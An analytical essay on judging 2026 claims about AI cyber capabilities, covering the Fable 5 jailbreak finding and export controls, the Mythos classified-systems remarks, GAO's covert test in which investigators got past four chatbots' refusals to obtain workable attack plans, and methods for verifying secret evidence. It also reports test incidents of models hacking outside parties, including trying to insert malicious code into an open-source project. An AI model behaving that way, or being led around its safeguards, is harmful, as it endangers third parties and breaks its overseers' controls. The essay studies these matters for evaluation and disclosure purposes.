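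Nearly every model can pass an easy test, so such a test can't show what the strongest model can do or how far the same technique would go on harder work. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which couldn't show whether the technique also gave access to Fable 5's full ability. To find out, testers would need to give Fable 5 difficult tasks with its safeguards on, with them bypassed, and with them off. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't include such a test.

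### The fix

Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials insisted on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. If officials did demand this, they accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, though Anthropic still said that no model is likely to be fully jailbreak-proof. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned for a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June.

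A 99% block rate is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that catches a request once will probably catch it again. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

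The fix partly supports both Sacks and Moussouris. Sacks had said the problem should be easy to resolve, and Anthropic blocked the technique in under three weeks. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix it and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Moussouris's first claim looks wrong, at least for this technique, but Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

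The fix may also have done little to limit the help attackers can get. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and reproduce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user gets similar help.

### What each party stood to gain or lose

Everyone who described the evidence had some stake in how others saw it.

| Party | Interests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of its best public model; a planned share listing, soon after investors valued the company at $965 billion |
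| Amazon | At least $13 billion invested in Anthropic; income from supplying its computing; its own competing AI models; cloud customers who need protection from attacks |
| The administration | Responsibility for preventing attacks; several open disputes with Anthropic |
| Moussouris | A business in handling reports of flaws; a public position against export controls that hamper defenders; access to the paper through Anthropic |
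| The letter's signatories | Daily use of these models in security work; in some cases, jobs at companies that sell security products |

Amazon had conflicting interests. As an investor, it stood to lose from a warning that could take Anthropic's best product off the market, which makes it more likely that the concern was sincere, but it also competes with Anthropic and could gain from its trouble. Jassy told Bessent that all the leading models were a worry, though, which would be odd if the aim was to damage one rival. Herrera and Nolan also found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government. Its motives don't show whether the finding was serious, since a sincere warning can still overstate a danger.

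The administration's quarrel with Anthropic was public well before June. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, said that anyone linking the Fable 5 order to these disputes was wrong. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

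A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for the evidence behind a claim, but it can't replace that evidence. This applies to the critics' claims too. According to Axios, the administration cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her account of what was in the paper.

### What the government kept to itself

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department about its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

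Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said it was based on "our evaluation" of the risks of letting the model spread, but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing centre in the same department. Kessler also said other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

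Any such evaluation would be the most important evidence in the case, and it may rest on more than the Amazon report. The letter went out about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time to study Amazon's technique. An evaluation of the model itself could have started earlier, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

According to Anthropic's post, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The post gives no scores or test dates. If Anthropic's paraphrase is fair, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness was supposed to justify the order. The two views can be reconciled, since a safeguard that is strong overall can still have a narrow gap, and a gap may matter more when the model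 is unusually capable. CAISI's results would show whether that is the case here.

If the NSA found further ways past Fable's safeguards, neither Anthropic's two statements nor Moussouris's review describes them, and the comparison with other models didn't cover them. A second bypass that worked on harder targets could justify much of the official alarm, even though the Amazon report doesn't. But the government may have had nothing more than that report.

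Officials could have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a real danger, or because a closer look showed that there had never been much of one. Outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone. In August, senators were still complaining about the process and its transparency in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

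## What can be read from an official warning that gives no data?

Outsiders could examine part of the case against Fable 5 because a research paper existed and an outside expert had read it. Many official warnings come with nothing of the kind, only a remark at a hearing or a few pages of advice. Careful readers can still learn something from the wording, mostly about how much the speaker is claiming and how close the speaker was to the evidence. Five questions help:

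- Who observed the event, and how?
- Who passed the account on?
- What exactly does the speaker assert?
- Which step on the ladder of claims does that reach?
- What would prove it wrong?

Suppose a tenant in the office building tells a reporter that, according to the facilities manager, an AI model "got into nearly every room". The manager had read a contractor's report, which said the model found weak locks on most of the doors it examined. Nobody lied, but the claim changed from finding vulnerabilities to completing an intrusion. The reporter can't work out the contractor's findings from the tenant's account, but can notice that the tenant never saw the test and ask to speak to someone who did.

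### Senator Warner and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Fable 5 order, Senator Mark Warner argued at a Senate Banking Committee hearing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this had taken hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

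On 23 June an unnamed US official described the same testing more cautiously to the Associated Press. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

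The remark spread widely between those two dates. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces it from the hearing to The Economist, which quoted Warner accurately, and then to social media, where users turned it into news of a confirmed NSA breach.

| Who | How they knew | What they said in public | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers | They ran the test | Nothing | – |
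| General Rudd | Probably from the testers | Nothing; the NSA declined to comment | – |
| Senator Warner | Rudd told him | Mythos broke into almost all of "our" classified systems within hours | Completes an intrusion |
| The Economist | Warner's remark | The same, as a quotation | Completes an intrusion |
| Social media users | The Economist's article | The NSA has confirmed a breach | Causes harm in the field |
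| Unnamed official | Unknown | Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours | Finds a vulnerability |

The social media version wrongly described an exercise that the government had agreed to as an attack, and a senator's second-hand remark as an admission by the NSA. The second mistake matters more for weighing the evidence, because an agency's admission about its own networks would be far stronger evidence than a senator's report of what its head said in conversation.

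Shashank Joshi, who wrote The Economist's article, responded on X that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and regretted not adding caveats. His correction is sensible and gives readers a reason to be careful with Warner's remark. But "surely" suggests that he was reasoning from general knowledge and hadn't seen details of the test, and he added no facts about what Mythos did.

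The official's account does add that finding flaws within hours doesn't imply exploiting them within hours. That is less than some readers took from it, since Mythos may still have broken in. There are at least three possibilities. If Mythos found the flaws and exploited them later, Warner's remark overstated its speed. If human testers used its findings to get in, the remark gave the model too much credit. If nobody tried to exploit the flaws, the remark was wrong.

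The two accounts also differ in breadth. Warner said "almost all", while the official mentioned "certain vulnerabilities" and did not say what share of the systems was affected. A test that found flaws in three of a hundred systems would fit the official's words but not Warner's.

Both speakers may have had reasons to slant their accounts. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing, and a frightening example helped his case. The official may have wanted to reassure people about the government's most secret networks. Warner spoke under his own name at a public hearing, so a serious error could have hurt him. The official was anonymous but drew a technical distinction that Warner had not. The safest conclusion is that Mythos quickly found flaws in some highly sensitive systems, since both speakers agree on that. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both accounts may come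 from the same internal report.

Later news stories add little evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that finding flaws is different from exploiting them, but it relies on the same official as the Associated Press, so it isn't a second confirmation. Another lawmaker who heard Rudd's briefing could confirm that Warner repeated it correctly, but not that Rudd described the test correctly.

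Several facts that would decide how alarming the test was are still secret:

- **The systems.** "Our" could mean the NSA's systems, the military's or the whole government's. Nobody has said how many systems the testers tried.
- **The starting point.** Governments normally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so an outside attacker would first have to reach one. If the testers began inside with login details or source code, they skipped much of that work.
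- **The human help.** Expert testers may have chosen the targets, run other tools and sorted real flaws from false alarms.
- **The defences.** Staff may have been trying to stop the test, or they may have had orders to leave it alone.
- **The version.** Anthropic launched Mythos 5 only two days before the hearing, so the testers probably used the earlier Mythos Preview.
- **The baseline.** "Not in weeks" implies a comparison, presumably with human testers. Neither speaker said who had taken weeks, on which systems, or what those people could have done with an older model.

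The most important thing to know when judging uplift is the baseline, meaning what a good human team would find in the same systems. If such a team also finds flaws whenever it looks, the test shows that Mythos is fast and that the systems were already weak. It would be much more worrying if Mythos found flaws that experienced teams had missed for years. What Warner and the official said is consistent with either result.

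The test's records would prove Warner wrong if they showed that nobody gained access, or that the testers got into only a few of the systems they tried. Outsiders cannot check those records. They can infer almost nothing from the NSA's refusal to comment, since the agency seldom comments on such matters.

### The Five Eyes statement, line by line

On 22 June, the day before the official spoke to the Associated Press, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a different kind of warning, a three-page statement to company boards and executives titled *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

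The first two questions have no answer here because the statement reports no event and names no model, test, attack or victim. Its main forecast is that the most advanced models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", transforming both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The statement doesn't say who anticipates this or on what grounds. Intelligence agencies often attach a level of confidence, such as "moderate", to their published judgements, but this forecast has none.

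Similar wording can also make a danger look smaller. The August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office calls the concern behind the Fable 5 order undisclosed and "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". The phrase doesn't identify who described it that way, which matters because Anthropic thought the finding was minor and officials did not.

Sorting the Five Eyes statement's claims by type shows how few of them anyone could test:

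| What the agencies claim | Type of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of threats | General claim about the present | Figures showing no change in attacks, though the agencies don't say which figures to use |
| Attackers already use AI to move faster and more effectively | Claim about the present | For the use of AI, very little, since the evidence is good; for its effect, a comparison of attackers with and without AI |
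| AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation | Trend | Records showing that this time is steady or growing |
| Models will exceed expectations and transform attack and defence within months | Forecast | Nothing definite, because it has no measure and no end date |
| New vulnerabilities will emerge, and breaches will occur | Forecast | Nothing realistic; this is true every year |
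| Leaders should take five practical actions | Advice | Evidence that other measures would protect them better for the same money |

The claim about the time between discovery and exploitation is the most useful of these. If an agency published the typical number of days for each of the past few years, readers could see whether the time was falling and by how much. The agencies probably have such figures but didn't include any.

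The agencies use "months" in two claims, one much stronger than the other. Near the start, they apply it to models transforming cyber attack and defence. Near the end, they say that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. The second claim is easy to accept, since a single surprising model can make an assumption outdated. Readers who remember only "months, not years" may find the first claim as credible as the second. Neither claim gives a maximum number of months, and 3 months would call for a very different plan from 20.

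Each of the claims fits more than one step on the ladder. For example, "lowers barriers for malicious actors" would be true both of a model that explained known flaws to beginners and of one that completed intrusions by itself.

Six senior officials from five countries were willing to sign the warning, but their signatures aren't six independent findings. The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and stress that they share information about threats, so all six may be relying on the same few tests or incidents.

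The worst outcome the agencies describe is a breach that grows into a major operational and financial crisis. They write throughout about organisations, investors and customers, and never mention a government falling. Their warning therefore doesn't support a headline saying that AI could take down governments within months.

### A call to action, or evidence?

The agencies say their five actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The actions are to disconnect systems that needn't be exposed, install patches faster, deal with old unsupported systems, tighten control over who has access, and rehearse for incidents.

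This is the best argument in the statement's favour. Advice that would be sensible anyway doesn't need strong evidence about AI. Suppose the owner of the office building could install patches on the door computers within a week instead of a month, at an extra cost of $20,000 a year, and that a break-in would cost $1 million. The faster patching pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than

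20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 percentage points.

The owner might already believe that before hearing about any AI model. An owner who acts on the forecast loses little if it is wrong and has acted in time if it is right. The agencies may also have had classified reasons for their alarm, and publishing them could have shown attackers what works. If the agencies had waited until they could publish the evidence, the warning might have come after the attacks.

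Critics can reply that the forecast adds very little to this argument. Boards have heard this advice for years, and those that ignored it usually had a reason, such as the two years and several million dollars it might take to replace an old system that still runs a factory. To decide whether to start now, a board needs to know how much the danger has grown and for which kinds of system, and a forecast of "months" with no numbers doesn't provide that information. Urgent warnings without dates also lose their effect if the agencies repeat them each year.

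People can also use a general warning for purposes it doesn't mention. The agencies published theirs while the Fable 5 order was still in force, so a supporter of the order could have cited it as proof that advanced models were too dangerous to share, and an opponent could have cited the passage urging defenders to use AI. The text supports neither position because it contains nothing about restricting any model.

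The statement is therefore a good reason to patch faster and very weak evidence about what any particular model can do.

### Has the forecast come true?

The agencies didn't define success, so readers have to choose their own measure.

Judged by what models can do in tests, the forecast has held up well. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI is a government body, not part of "industry", but a model still clearly exceeded an expert's stated expectation within about five months of the statement.

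The forecasters deserve only some of the credit, because rapid progress was already public. In AISI's February trend, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Extending that trend from 22 June to 1 December would have predicted tasks a little more than twice as long.

Incidents disclosed after a warning may have happened before it. The test incidents that became public in July and August also made the agencies' warning look like an accurate forecast. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions aimed at outside parties in the British tests alone, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. But one of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, five months before the agencies made their forecast.

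The forecast looks weaker when judged by real attacks. In November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the subject in *AI and Cybersecurity*. The review finds that AI lets attackers "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks", which is much less than a fundamental transformation. But the emerging trends it lists include AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

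GAO's two example incidents date from February and June, so they can't show what changed after the statement. In the February case, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. This fits the agencies' advice better than their forecast, since strong authentication is part of their fourth action and might well have stopped the attack. In the June case, attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against security products, which is closer to a new way of working.

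GAO reports that AI has brought real gains for defence, but that defenders find AI security tools hard to test and lack data and guidance on using them. The public record therefore supports the forecast for what models can do in tests, but doesn't yet show that AI has transformed real attacks or everyday defence.

### A warning with a method attached

GAO published a different kind of warning two days before that review. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814) describes a covert test of the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The test concerned physical attacks, so it is not evidence about computer security controls. The report is still a useful contrast because GAO explained how it reached its conclusion while keeping the dangerous details secret.

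GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, an attack on people and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. In spring 2026 its investigators tried to get each chatbot to produce a plan. Every chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, and the investigators got past them each time with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged all four viable.

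The five questions are easy to answer here. GAO's own investigators observed the result, and GAO reported it directly. It specifically claims that four named products, despite their safeguards, produced plans that experts found workable. On the physical equivalent of the ladder, this is a design that experts believe would work but that nobody carried out. The claim would be wrong if the experts had misjudged the plans, and the checks did find mistakes in them. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place, and that investigators visiting a site in another case found high walls that the plan hadn't allowed for.

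GAO calls the chatbots Platforms A to D and doesn't reveal which is which. This prevents anyone from using the report to choose the most helpful chatbot for an attack. Because all four failed, leaving out the names hardly affects the main point, but readers can't compare the companies' safeguards.

The companies had more information than the public, though perhaps not enough. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked. According to Mascaro, Anthropic replied that it couldn't verify them, but accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google pointed out that GAO had tested older models. That is a fair objection to using the result to describe today's chatbots, since about seven months passed between the April tests and the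 report's release on 18 November.

ABC News also reports that GAO ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. At the usual 95% level, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 5%. Four successes in four attempts are better evidence. If the attempts were independent, the average rate across the four chatbots would be at least

0.05^(1/4) = 0.47,

or 47%. That applies to GAO's investigators working for several hours with known ways around the safeguards. A less experienced user might do worse, and GAO says itself that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

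The biggest gap is in the evidence for uplift. The public summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the information "wasn't new", and that the chatbots assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". That claim about speed needs a comparison, but the summary doesn't describe any group that tried to make the same plans with a search engine. "Weeks or months" may be a sound expert estimate, but without a comparison group, the test measured how fast the chatbots were, not how much time they saved. The test is strong evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could fail, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots made an attack more likely to succeed.

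Because GAO described its method, readers can also tell when someone claims more than the result supports. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress it was only a matter of time before someone used AI to carry out a major attack. GAO's test can't establish either claim, since its investigators never intended to attack anyone. Her first claim has better support in an ABC News report that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings.

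## How can evidence be checked without being published?

GAO kept its attack plans secret but disclosed how it tested the chatbots. Others with evidence can't always publish that much, and some don't want to. Their reason for secrecy determines how long the evidence has to stay hidden and who could safely examine it in the meantime.

### Why people withhold evidence

The most urgent reason to withhold evidence is that a vulnerability has no patch yet. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, software makers had yet to patch over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found. This reason is temporary, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws that the company reports before 2027.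 For flaws reported later, Anthropic aims to share details within 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and within 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

Intelligence sources can stay sensitive for much longer than the details of a software vulnerability, which become less sensitive once it is patched. If an agency reads a foreign group's messages and learns that the group uses a certain model, publishing those messages would end the agency's access to them.

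Classification has formal time limits, but they are too long to help here. Under Executive Order 13526, which set the US rules in 2009, officials must choose a declassification date when they classify a document. The date is normally within 10 years and can be up to 25 years away, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources. Evidence about a 2026 model could therefore stay classified until 2036 or later, when few people will need to know what that model could do.

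Commercial secrecy lasts as long as the contract or competitive advantage behind it, but the company can often end it early. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, around 50 technology and finance companies plus the Pentagon, first tested Mythos Preview under confidentiality terms. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. A critic quoted in Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. That seems right, since a company can protect its trade secrets by contract and still let partners report dangerous flaws.

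A report can remain politically embarrassing indefinitely. The 2009 US executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but an agency can leave a report unpublished without classifying it.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a conference in Virginia testing several companies' AI systems for a NIST study, and found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises a WIRED investigation in which several people familiar with the matter said the finished report stayed unpublished to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

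The sources are anonymous, and a list of 139 working bypasses could have helped people misuse the systems, so safety may have played some part in the decision not to publish. But safety would have justified a delay or some deletions, and company representatives were at the event and could start repairs. The researchers also found that some categories in NIST's own testing framework were too vague to use. NIST could have published that finding without helping attackers.

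### Sealing a report now and opening it later

A commitment lets the holder of a secret report prove later that it hasn't changed. It relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Recovering the file from the string is impractical.

Suppose a tester has a report showing that a model can open the office building's doors, and the door maker hasn't fixed the flaw yet.

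1. The tester generates a long random value, r.
2. The tester joins r to the report and computes the hash, c = H(r + report).
3. The tester publishes c, and an outside archive saves a dated copy.
4. Once the maker has fixed the doors, the tester publishes both the report and r.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation. If the answer is c, the report is the same one the tester had on the archived date.

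Without the random value, if the report only named a product and a type of flaw, a thief could guess its contents by hashing every likely combination. With 500 products and 40 types of flaw, that is 20,000 guesses, which a laptop can try in an instant. Adding a 256-bit random value makes the search infeasible.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the files behind their own commitments "could be empty". A matching hash also doesn't show what the tester left out. A tester could commit to 20 reports, each naming a different make of door as faulty, and publish only the one that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments the tester made and what happened to each of them. Even then, they won't learn about failed attempts if the tester committed only to successes.

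In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes as commitments to vulnerabilities and exploits found with Mythos Preview. The vulnerabilities and exploits affect web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and the software that runs virtual machines. The 15 hashes probably represent 12 findings, because six of them seem to be three pairs, each with one hash for a report and one for its code.

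The post describes each commitment as a plain hash of a document and doesn't mention a random value. The documents probably still stay secret, since nobody is likely to guess a technical report word for word. Anthropic would also struggle to cheat by preparing two documents with the same hash, because with 224-bit hashes that would take about 2^112 attempts, or 5 followed by 33 zeros.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 as bare hashes. The deadline probably hadn't passed, because the document for a flaw reported on the day of the post wasn't due until 20 August. By December the deadline had passed for every flaw Anthropic reported before late July, and anyone can check whether it kept its promise by looking for links where the hashes were. A companion announcement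 from Anthropic promised the details only "after a fix is in place", which sets no final date if the maker never fixes the flaw.

Anthropic has since made many more commitments in a separate public ledger, which opened on 22 May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) counts 7,349 entries on 2 November, including 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates. The 217 entries it counts as marked fixed are the best guide to how many anyone can now check. To check one, a reader downloads the file from the finding's page, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the ledger.

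The ledger makes selective opening easier to spot than the April list does. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that hashes stay on the ledger even when the company withdraws a finding. Outsiders can therefore count the withdrawals, but if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, they see only a hash and a date, not what went wrong. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an archived copy of the page is better proof of timing.

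### When the software maker agrees

Coordinated disclosure means that someone other than the finder assesses the flaw. The software's maker has to decide whether the report warrants a fix, and if it releases one, outsiders can compare the old version with the new.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has given one of the clearest confirmations of Mythos Preview's work. Firefox 150 includes fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model identified, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) attributes Mozilla's announcement to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

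Mozilla's count is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser. It doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have used. The jump from 22 to 271 isn't a fair measure of how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, because the two searches may have covered different code and used different amounts of computing. A real bug isn't always a security problem. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were genuine, but Firefox 148 had only 22 security-sensitive fixes.

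Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its search through open-source software, where volunteers often maintain the code. On 2 November it gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
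| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes severe ones for review. The 94% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Of the 5,087 findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 reached them without any outside check.

Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than its confirmation rate, though a slower one. Only 12% of the reported findings have a patch so far. This low share is weak evidence that the rest are false alarms, because maintainers are short of time. In May, Anthropic described the human work of sorting, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck.

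In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the ledger for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and found problems that are not visible in the headline totals. For 18 findings, the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw, so somebody else had probably found it first. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

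The firms Anthropic hired agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often than maintainers did, matching them exactly for 88% of the findings they had assessed. Anthropic says maintainers often apply rules specific to their project. The two comparisons cover different findings, but the gap is a good reason to prefer the judgement of maintainers, who have to do the repairs.

Disclosure deadlines help outsiders check evidence only if someone enforces them. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic disclosing them. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so the delays may not have broken any rule.

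### Review by an expert who promises secrecy

An expert who signs a confidentiality agreement can read all the evidence and tell the public what kind it is, as Moussouris did with the Amazon paper. The review can happen within days, before any patch exists. If the records are good enough, the expert can also judge whether the finding is new and whether it would help an attacker.

The value of the review depends on its terms. Suppose a company shows its evidence to four experts, and each may speak only with the company's permission. If only two of the four are impressed, the public may hear from just those two. The company could prevent this by naming the experts before they start and agreeing to publish each expert's conclusions, with only dangerous details removed.

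Experts also need more than a finished report. The firms that review Anthropic's findings reproduce each flaw themselves, which is much better than reading a description of it. But they don't choose which findings they receive or which models to compare, so their work confirms that the flaws are real but doesn't measure what Mythos adds.

Companies sometimes give outsiders more limited access. Anthropic removed passages from a public risk report because it thought they would aid misuse or expose commercial secrets, and said that some outside reviewers would see the missing text. This protects against misleading deletions only if the reviewers can publicly report any they find.

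### Repeating the test

A government institute can test the model itself. AISI did this with Mythos Preview in April, using its own practice targets. The testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access, an important condition included in OODA Loop's partial reprint of the results.

AISI's results support Anthropic's general claim about the model, and AISI had no product to sell. The results don't confirm any particular flaw behind the April commitments, because AISI ran different tests. An institute can get closer to measuring uplift by running older models through the same tests, but measuring it fully still requires a trial with people.

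The main difficulty is getting access to the models. In June, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, but this is a voluntary commitment by one company. Even with access, an institute can only repeat tests of what a model can do, because it can't rerun a past intrusion to check who or what carried it out.

### Secret annexes and closed briefings

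When evidence is classified, an agency can publish an unclassified summary and put the evidence in an annex for people with clearance. Those people can compare the two, which should discourage exaggeration. The summary has to be specific because everyone else learns only what it contains.

A summary of the Mythos tests on classified systems, for example, could include whether testers gained access and how long the same work took human testers, since neither fact would point an attacker to a particular flaw. Instead, the public got a remark from an unnamed official. The next day, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the findings as "confirmed" by the US government.

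Officials can also brief an oversight committee in private. Lawmakers can ask difficult questions, and misleading them can carry legal penalties. But lawmakers usually hear conclusions instead of reading test records, and Senator Warner's account of the Mythos tests shows how uncertain a claim can be by the time it reaches the public. A committee would learn more if it sent cleared technical staff to read the records. It could then publish their answers to a few fixed questions.

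Lawmakers don't always get full answers, even when the subject isn't classified. After Anthropic disclosed its test incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar sent the company questions, then a second letter listing those it had not fully answered. These included which models and dates the company's search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic's count later rose to four.

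### Proving a flaw exists without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the office building has a ring-shaped corridor with one entrance and a locked door on the far side. A tester claims they can open the door but won't show how. The tester walks in and turns left or right while the checker looks away. The checker then calls out which side the tester must return from.

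A tester who can open the door can always obey. One who can't will obey only by having happened to choose that side, which is a chance of one half. After 20 rounds, the chance of bluffing successfully is

(1/2)^20,

or about one in a million. The checker is now convinced that the tester can open the door, but has learned nothing about how.

With software, the tester proves knowledge of a secret input x for which

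C(x) = 1.

Here C is a public calculation that runs the program on x and gives 1 if the program breaks a stated security rule and 0 if it doesn't. The programme manager at DARPA, which paid for much of this research, gave SC Media a similar explanation. In many of these systems, the tester first commits to x and then answers random mathematical checks on the calculation. These checks serve the same purpose as the checker's calls in the corridor.

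Researchers wanted zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws because publishing a flaw can harm the software's users, but telling only the maker lets the maker ignore it (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, *Cheesecloth*, 2023). DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced working demonstrations by teams led by the companies Galois and Trail of Bits. Galois proved that there was a flaw in the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. In the Trail of Bits project, according to Space War, researchers proved that they could unlock a smart lock without revealing the flaw or the exploit. That project's proofs took between 23 and 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer, and the largest was 1.1 gigabytes.

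These were small devices, and a modern browser or operating system is far more complicated. Cuéllar and colleagues built a tool called Cheesecloth to prove that real-world software has flaws. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* says the tool can selectively reveal parts of a program's behaviour. Users have to choose those parts carefully, because they might also give an attacker a hint. None of the main warnings of 2026 appears to have come with a zero-knowledge proof.

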